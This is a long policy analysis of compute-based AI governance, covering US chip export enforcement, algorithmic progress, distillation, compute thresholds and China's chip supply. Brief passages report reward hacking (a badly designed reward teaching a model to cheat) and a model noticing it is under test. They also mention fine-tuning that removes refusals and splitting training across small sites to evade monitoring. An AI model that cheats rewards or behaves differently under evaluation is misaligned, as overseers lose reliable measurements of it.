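On this account, the system worked, because officials spotted a suspicious buyer, its main supplier stopped selling to it, and the case went to prosecutors, who handle criminal charges anyway. But the trade records continue for eight months after Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed ended, so the company may have kept buying from others. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and faces no charges.

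News organisations have given a less flattering account. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) cites a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had given permission. The staff declined a meeting. YAC News, drawing on other outlets' reporting, adds that the lawyer had phoned Kessler earlier, and that some weeks after the call investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. They were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications.

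BIS replied that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book". A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents to do that and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said its lawyer had called to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. The order of events does not prove that the call led to the instruction, or that the instruction changed the outcome. But the joint statement does not mention the alleged restriction. Whatever the motive, an investigator who needs a political appointee's permission to question a supplier has lost some independence.

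Singapore's government asked Washington for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. BIS agents need Singapore's police to gain entry for inspections, so BIS could lose future inspections if it gets a reputation for not helping in return.

Megaspeed may not be an isolated case. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), current and former insiders accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials of obstructing investigations. According to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips almost stopped in 2025, and frustrated investigators began passing cases to the FBI.

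These claims come largely from anonymous sources, and the department can point to seventeen defendants charged in six separate investigations into chip smuggling under the current administration, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department. Some cases therefore went ahead, but the charges don't show how many did not. Congress may find out more. House Democrats demanded records on the Megaspeed case by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

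### Trade deals and fines

An elected government is entitled to decide that access to rare-earth minerals matters more than keeping a particular chip out of China. The US government did something like this in July 2025, when it eased its block on Nvidia's H20 during talks with China about rare earths. In a letter that month, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked why the government was lifting controls it had justified on security grounds three months earlier.

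When the government changes a rule openly, exporters and allies know where they stand and Congress can object, which is different from leaving the rule in place and not enforcing it. The handling of the Entity List falls somewhere between the two. Warren wrote in July 2026 that BIS had added no company since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023, and cited reports that it had declined to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The list was still in force, but a smuggler who set up a new company that winter had little reason to fear being added to it. Allies will notice this too, because a Dutch minister who asks ASML to give up sales in China needs some confidence that Washington won't trade away its own controls a few months later.

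BIS's leaders prefer to judge the agency by its fines. Kessler testified that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. These are real penalties against large companies, but a few cases make up much of the total. The three settlements Kessler named, with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, add up to $383 million over about a year. They involved chipmaking equipment, design software, and car software and electronics rather than AI chips.

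Fines are a poor measure of enforcement against chip smuggling because smugglers often work through shell companies with nothing to seize. In April 2026 Lutnick told Congress that extra agents would "make way, way more revenue" for the country through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). An agency that must justify its budget through fines has a reason to pursue rich American companies for old paperwork violations before it pursues foreign trading firms that have recently closed.

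### How many chips get through

A better measure would be the share of controlled chips that smugglers divert, but nobody can observe it directly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because any such estimate relies on incomplete evidence, such as press reports and known cases, and has to allow for undetected smuggling.

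Criminal cases provide a rough check on the think tank's estimate. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring that exported at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Amo. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips. The Super Micro case is much larger. If "multi-billion" means $2 billion, and a complete server costs about $40,000 for each chip inside, the alleged scheme moved some 50,000 chips. Even if it ran for two or three years, that case alone would suggest that the bottom of the think tank's range is too low.

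The median estimate may also be too low. At $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion, and the joint statement values the chips in its six investigations at "billions of dollars". If both figures are right, investigators have found a large share of a trade that smugglers try to hide. This is possible if a few big schemes dominate smuggling, as the Super Micro charges suggest. Otherwise the total is probably higher than 140,000 a year. The comparison is loose, because the charges cover more than one year and prosecutors still have to prove many of them.

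Even the median estimate is nearly three times the number of chips needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in two months. How much the smuggled chips have helped Chinese developers depends on how the developers use them and what else they can get.

### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would leave BIS short of resources, so they want private firms to do much of the checking. BIS would accredit independent auditors, who could trace documents, visit data centres and review exporters' customer checks. It could make an audit a condition of a licence, so the companies that profit from the sale would pay for the audit. Avellar and Grunewald also propose an online platform where companies would upload their records and language models would compare them. Officials would then investigate any discrepancies.

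The main advantage of auditing firms is scale. They already have offices in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur and can hire as demand grows, without waiting for Congress. They can also pay engineers more than the federal government can.

The danger is that exporters will choose lenient auditors. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported that dirty factories were just within the limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system, in which the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. BIS could copy all three features, though smuggling is harder to audit than factory emissions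 because it is easier for a smuggler to prepare a convincing fake than for a factory to disguise a chimney.

BIS would need to plan its repeat inspections carefully. Suppose auditors make 5,000 visits a year and miss a violation in 5 percent of them, and BIS repeats 100 visits at random. If the second inspection always finds what the first one missed, BIS has a 99 percent chance of discovering at least one failure. But an auditing firm that made 500 of the visits would face only about ten repeats, and BIS would have a 40 percent chance of discovering a failure by that firm. To raise the chance to 95 percent, BIS would have to repeat about 60 of the firm's visits. With 715 visits a year of its own, it could do that for about a dozen firms, with no visits left for other work. It would do better to accredit only a few auditing firms and concentrate its repeats on those that reported unusually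 few violations.

Auditors also need the owner's permission to enter a foreign building, and an owner will agree only if it needs something from BIS. The November 2026 rule helps because most buyers of new chips in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries now need a licence. A company that already has its chips and doesn't plan to buy more could still refuse.

### Would more money fix the agency?

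BIS is understaffed, and a larger budget would ease some of its problems. Kessler says agents have more cases and leads than they can handle. More licensing officers could shorten the queue, and 40 more officers abroad would nearly triple the number of visits. A government building a similar agency from scratch would have to start by hiring people.

But BIS's recent history supports the sceptics on several points. Its funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, or rose by about half after inflation, while the licensing side had a net gain of one post. The Commerce Department has told auditors that it will not respond further on the workforce plan or the shared information, although these are among the cheapest improvements. And if the allegations about Nvidia are true, doubling the number of agents would mostly increase the number of cases that senior officials hold up.

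BIS's leaders also have other priorities. The agency runs the investigations behind the president's tariffs on steel, cars, semiconductors and other goods, and the 2027 budget request includes $20 million and 40 posts for that work. Tariffs bring in revenue and get more public attention than blocked chip exports. Congress could reserve part of the budget for chip enforcement so that officials could not move the money to new tariff investigations.

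It could also attach conditions that protect investigators. These could require BIS to record every contact between a company and a political appointee about an open case, and to tell the oversight committees when a case has been on hold for more than, say, 90 days. They could also give agents an explicit right to take a case to the FBI without their superiors' permission, since some reportedly turned to the FBI in 2025 when their inquiries stalled. A president who wanted to protect a company could still appoint compliant people at the top of both departments, but it would be harder to hide the interference because the committees would see which cases had stopped and who had contacted appointees beforehand.

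## Does computing power still determine what AI can do?

An agency could know where every large cluster was and still have little influence over AI if developers no longer needed large clusters. Anthropic gave regulators reason to worry about this on 4 December 2026, when it disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. That is below the thresholds in California's and New York's laws.

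### Why more compute makes better models

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides its compute sensibly between weights and tokens, ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the rest of the error, and a thousand times the compute removes about 65 percent. OpenAI used a curve of this kind to predict GPT-4's loss from training runs that each used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

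A regulator cannot tell from a predictable loss when a dangerous ability will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would emerge at which loss (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured abilities more directly by combining 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It models a model's score as C = k × ln(F) + b, where F is the training compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. Among models that shared the same methods, k averaged 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

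Leading developers keep buying more compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Some of this money pays for serving customers, so the totals overstate how much developers value training. But they would be unlikely to spend this much if a few thousand chips were enough to compete.

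### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress raises b in the formula above, so a model can reach the same score with less compute. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models, which means the compute needed for a fixed score fell about sixfold a year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6).

That estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

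Other estimates vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold. Barnett cites studies with estimates ranging from 3- to 60-fold. Even the low estimates are fast for computing. Better algorithms in other fields have often effectively doubled the available compute every one to two years, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whereas a sixfold annual gain doubles it in less than five months.

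The table shows how the requirements would change for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Training it within a year currently takes about 8,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed.

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | H100s to train it in a year, three years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 297 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 |
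| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1, for two weeks |

At the sixfold rate, a customer renting the 758 H100s that the remote access rule allows could do in 18 days in late 2029 what would take more than ten years today. The price of chips of the same speed is also falling about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of a fixed ability would fall nearly eightfold a year.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much past progress came from compute. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the International AI Safety Report. With k at 0.168, this growth adds 0.27 points a year, while better methods add 0.30. Compute therefore accounts for a little under half of the progress. Its share is 55 percent with the values for Llama 2 alone and a third with those for Llama 3.1. On any of these estimates, a government that froze training compute would slow progress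 considerably but not stop it.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed the low training figures to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the totals include reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run.

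There is a similar example at OpenAI. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suspects that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26. He guesses around 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger successor. Anthropic has not published totals for individual models, so outsiders can't check this. If Nesov is right, the best models still require very large training runs, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover them but miss somewhat weaker ones. Those weaker models may be as capable as the best models of a year earlier, which would still worry anyone who considered the earlier models dangerous.

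Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is consistent with the low totals because developers use compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. They also use it to produce synthetic data. A government that wants to slow algorithmic progress could therefore try to limit the compute available for research as well as the size of the final training run.

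*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the rate of AI progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, halving research compute would slow progress by 27 percent. But if AI's work raised effective labour tenfold, officials would have to remove 94 percent of research compute to cancel the gain. The exponents are rough, but the calculation shows why a limit on research compute would have to be severe to offset AI's contribution. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

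### Better algorithms help the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, accept that efficiency gives more people access to a given ability, but point out that it also lets the developers with the most compute build more capable models. A small laboratory may be able to train last year's frontier model, while the largest company applies the same improvement to a far bigger run. The largest developers would therefore usually discover a new dangerous ability first, which would give them and their governments some time to prepare.

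The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present ability. Suppose the leader has 100 times as much training compute as the follower, and the follower's compute never grows. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the follower needs 2.6 years. At threefold a year it needs 4.2 years, and at 60-fold it needs 1.1. If both use the same algorithms, the gap between them on the scale never changes, because each improvement adds the same number of points to both.

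The leader may gain more than this suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements save a larger proportion of compute in large runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a change in a model's design saves only about 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. An algorithm like this would help a company with 100,000 chips much more than someone with a few dozen. However, a follower that copies published methods does not have to do the research to find them.

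The argument is reassuring for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but much less so for one that wants to stop anyone from building a particular kind of model, because the follower will still build it eventually.

### Reinforcement learning and longer inference

Developers can also improve a model greatly after its initial training, or pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models' pretraining loss with their abilities after reinforcement learning. The table's scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different data, so the losses are comparable only within each company.

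| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models have almost the same pretraining loss. It also beats GPT-4.5, which did better in pretraining. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering.

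This kind of training sped up progress across the field. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from improvements made after pretraining.

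Pretraining has since become important again. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models. One explanation, which *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues for, is that OpenAI scaled up pretraining after two years of failing to, and applied two years of accumulated research at the same time. If so, pretraining compute still produces large gains, although the loss figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from the research.

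Inference scaling means using more compute each time a model runs. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem repeatedly and keep the best result. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, 30 attempts give a 96 percent chance of at least one success, which the user can identify if they can check the answers. The user then has a more capable system for 30 times the running cost, with no additional training compute.

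Reinforcement learning and longer inference both use compute, so what AI can do still depends on chips. But they weaken any rule that counts only pretraining, and a training threshold doesn't count inference at all. Barnett suggests that inference might need monitoring too, but notes that if dangerous results required a lot of it, only large clusters that inspectors already monitored could supply it. Monitoring those clusters would cover a company running thousands of copies of a model for months, but not a single design problem that a small cluster could solve in a week.

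### Distillation

Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which gives the weaker model some of the benefit of the stronger one's training without repeating it.

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to improve a model with 32 billion weights. Its researchers gave one copy extensive reinforcement learning and trained another on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with R1, a much bigger DeepSeek model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the copy with reinforcement learning scored 47 percent and the copy trained on the examples scored 72.6 percent. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, training on all of them once would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which a thousand H100s could do in just over an hour.

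Neither a training threshold nor an export control would catch distillation, because the student model's developer needs only an ordinary customer account with the company that runs the strong model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate, so the compute needed to follow the leaders may be falling by more than sixfold a year.

But distillation requires someone to train a strong model first. DeepSeek's researchers expected that going beyond the existing frontier would still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore reduces the advantage of having more compute but does not eliminate it. The company with the strong model can also restrict access by checking customers, limiting suspicious volumes of questions and hiding the model's reasoning. It can prevent outsiders from distilling the model at all by keeping it for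 internal use, but it would then lose the revenue from selling access.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek's experiment makes a large effect plausible, but it used DeepSeek's own strong model, whose full reasoning the researchers could see. Customers of American companies usually get less to learn from.

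### Training across many sites

Spreading a training run over several sites is hard because the chips constantly exchange results. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, has about two terabytes to exchange. This takes 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, so training would be impractically slow if the exchange happened after every ten-second step.

Distributed training reduces the number of exchanges by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while before all the sites combine their changes and continue. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that eight groups of chips could train a small language model this way while communicating 500 times less. If the trillion-weight model's sites exchanged results every 500 steps, they would train for 83 minutes between exchanges, and the 27-minute exchanges would add about a third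 to the training time. Compressing the data would reduce the delay further.

The method works outside the laboratory. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across distant sites, because each can generate attempts at problems and send back only the text.

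Distributed training doesn't reduce the total compute that a developer needs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of sites with 16 or more H100s, so a developer who wanted to stay hidden could put 15 at each site. Completing 10^26 FLOP within a year would take more than 530 such sites, which would be very hard to keep secret. But if the compute needed for the same ability fell sixfold each year, three sites would be enough after three years.

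Limited memory at each site is another obstacle. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory, and ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight, so each site could train a model of at most about 75 billion weights. A larger model would have to be split between sites, which would again require constant communication. Barnett therefore mentions a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters. Officials could also lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. Both are more intrusive, and Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might disguise its traffic.

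### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use the trained model for free. Barnett estimates that a frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Even the largest open models fit in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 1.1 terabytes in total.

The users can also change the model. Training a trillion-weight model on another 100 million tokens takes at most 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The same server could do this in about two days if the user adjusts only a small add-on to the weights. A few days of training can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and rules about large clusters would not cover training on this scale.

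Compute still limits how much anyone can do with an open model. One server can't replace the workforce of a large company or run a hundred thousand agents. After a model is published, chip controls therefore keep some value against harms that require scale, such as flooding a country with personalised propaganda, but almost none where a single good answer is enough to cause harm. Chip controls can prevent or delay the training of a dangerous open model, but a government worried about its release also needs rules on publication and on securing weights against theft.

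### Are training thresholds a good measure of risk?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, argued that the computing power used to train a model is an unreliable guide to what it can do. Hooker pointed out that small new models often outperform much larger old ones. For example, Falcon 180B, released in 2023, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Meta's Llama 3 8B surpassed it some months later with about 7 × 10^23. Hooker also noted that measuring training compute misses improvements made after training, and recommended thresholds that change over time, used alongside other measures of risk.

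Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds the same year, but only as an initial filter for deciding which models to look at more closely. They considered training compute the best measure for this because it is easy to calculate, developers know it before release, and it correlates with ability. They argued that regulators should then examine what those models can do before imposing costly requirements.

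Later evidence supports Hooker's point that a fixed threshold quickly goes out of date. Anthropic backed California's threshold of 10^26 as a starting point, but now says that most of its 2026 models fall below it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. Since June the company has proposed 10^25 instead. At a rate of sixfold a year, that tenfold cut makes up for only 15 months of algorithmic progress.

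David Sacks objected that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models and could burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The first claim fits poorly with Anthropic's figures, which put most of its models much closer to the threshold. The concern about small developers is reasonable, but a revenue condition like those in the state laws would address much of it. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

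Heim and Koessler's narrower claim, that training compute is useful as a first filter, has held up better. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is still more likely to need attention than one trained with 10^22, and no other measure is as easy to apply before a model exists. But a threshold of 10^26 FLOP now misses so many models that need attention that regulators can't treat a model below it as safe.

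OpenAI has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare this loss, and suggests common limits that they would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as compute. Developers could also measure it before the riskier stages of reinforcement learning.

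Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. A loss limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers could also make their loss look worse to avoid the limit, and they would lose little by doing so because customers don't pay for low loss. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with stronger pretraining misbehaved somewhat less. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, scored 3.19 for misbehaviour, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was in a test. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument, but the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 uses OpenAI's own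 losses and is hard to dismiss.

Anthropic would combine loss with tests of finished models' abilities, checks on whether the models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research the models do themselves. This would track risk more closely than any single number, but it would require evaluators inside the companies, whereas an outsider can estimate training compute from the chips used and the training time.

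### What remains for each purpose

Compute can still help a government see who is building what, but a record of large training runs is no longer enough. Officials would do better to ask how much compute each company has and how the company divides it between uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that division. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log the chip-hours, purpose and user of every job. In their illustration, research on new capabilities normally takes 66 percent of a company's compute, but 20 percent under an agreed slowdown. Under the formula that Tadepalli uses, this cut would slow progress by about 42 percent. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could cheat a basic version of the system, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent.

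The premise that computing power determines what AI can do still holds for deciding who gets compute, as long as the aim is a relative advantage. A hundredfold lead in chips gives an advantage of one to four years on the estimates above, less whatever the follower gains from distillation and open weights. A government has to maintain that gap continually, because an ability it withholds today will be within the follower's reach in a few years.

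Algorithmic progress threatens a halt more than any other policy. Suppose a ban covered all clusters above the limit of 16 H100s, and the forbidden ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed sixfold a year, then after about three and a half years one unmonitored cluster just below the limit could train a model with that ability in a year. At threefold a year this point would take almost six years to reach, and at 60-fold about 18 months. If the ability takes 10^27 FLOP today, the sixfold case lengthens by 15 months. Banning large clusters would also slow research and so lengthen these periods, by an amount that nobody can estimate well. To hold for decades, a halt would also need the restrictions on research that Barnett's regime includes, and a few researchers with a small cluster would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre.

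## Have export controls held back Chinese AI?

To govern AI through compute, a government has to keep chips from people who badly want them and can pay for them. The US effort to keep chips from China, which began in October 2022, is the largest such attempt so far.

### What would count as success

American officials have never settled what the controls should achieve. Kendler described them as an effort to keep the widest possible lead over China, but in February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the US government had still not decided whether to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or merely shape how they develop.

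The controls could leave Chinese developers with fewer chips, delay their models, limit how much people in China use AI, or deny benefits to the Chinese military. One effect can occur without the others. For example, a country short of chips can still use most of them to train one excellent model, then struggle to serve it to the public.

The military benefit of export controls is the hardest to judge. Armed forces rarely disclose what AI they use, and a few thousand chips would be enough for a lot of military work, such as sorting satellite images. A large fall in China's total compute might therefore make no difference to its military.

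All four tests also require a comparison with a China that could buy any chip. Even then, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones because they have less money. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. But the controls may also explain part of that spending gap, because they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

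DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on four benchmarks in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, so the model is good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly drafted but little evidence about the rules that replaced it. Many people nonetheless took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed.

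### How much compute China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI says their share has fallen over time. This count excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch also estimates from customs data that China has received about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022, including chips made in China. That estimate is based on where chips end up, not who owns them.

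The two estimates are fairly consistent. Five percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is about a million. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China's share to about 8 percent.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for use on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Companies later did the same work over the network. Huxiu cites an estimate that they could use about a million H100-equivalents abroad, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia.

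That figure is plausible but may be high. The computers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, drew 900 megawatts in 2025, up from 10 in 2021. That is enough to run about 700,000 H100s for Chinese customers, at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server, but only if the data centres held nothing else and served no one else. Capacity across the region could be higher, because newer chips do more work per watt and other parts of the region also have data centres.

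| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Period | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own legally | About 1 million | End of 2025 | Company disclosures and analysts' estimates |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Up to the end of 2025 | Indictments, press reports and modelling |
| Chips available to rent abroad | About 1 million | Reported November 2026 | Estimate in the Chinese press |

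The total of about 2.7 million is rough because it combines figures from different dates, but smuggling and renting seem to have supplied more than half of the compute available to Chinese developers. Renting was legal until November 2026, so the large rented share is due more to a gap in the rules than to poor enforcement.

China's share of the world's AI computing power can fall even while its own stock grows quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. China would have to match that rate to keep its share of new chips.

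### What limits Huawei

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, called Ascend. During 2025 it overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least in rated speed, mainly because sales of Nvidia's H20 chip had stopped. Epoch AI compares the two companies' output in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
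| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei is forecast to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026 but less than 4 percent as much computing power, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips, up from 507,000 in 2024, so the chip count is reasonably reliable.

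Export controls on chipmaking equipment explain much of the difference in speed. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, has no EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

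Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If SMIC's process left a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre and a single defect ruined a piece, about 26 percent of pieces measuring 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45 percent of pieces measuring 400. Huawei moved from two pieces of about 665 square millimetres in its 2025 chip to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950, and Epoch thinks the likely reason was yield, the share of pieces that work.

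Memory is currently the tighter limit. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign-made stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls on it took effect. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it forecasts for that year, it expects only 240,000 to have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. It expects about 750,000 to use slower memory and the other 510,000 to depend on the stockpile or on smuggling.

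If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would reach about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. That forecast is probably too low, because Huawei can keep selling chips with slower memory, although its published plans do not include any. In an optimistic case, with a huge expansion of Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of Epoch's forecast for Nvidia in 2028, but more than half of all the AI compute the world had at the end of 2025.

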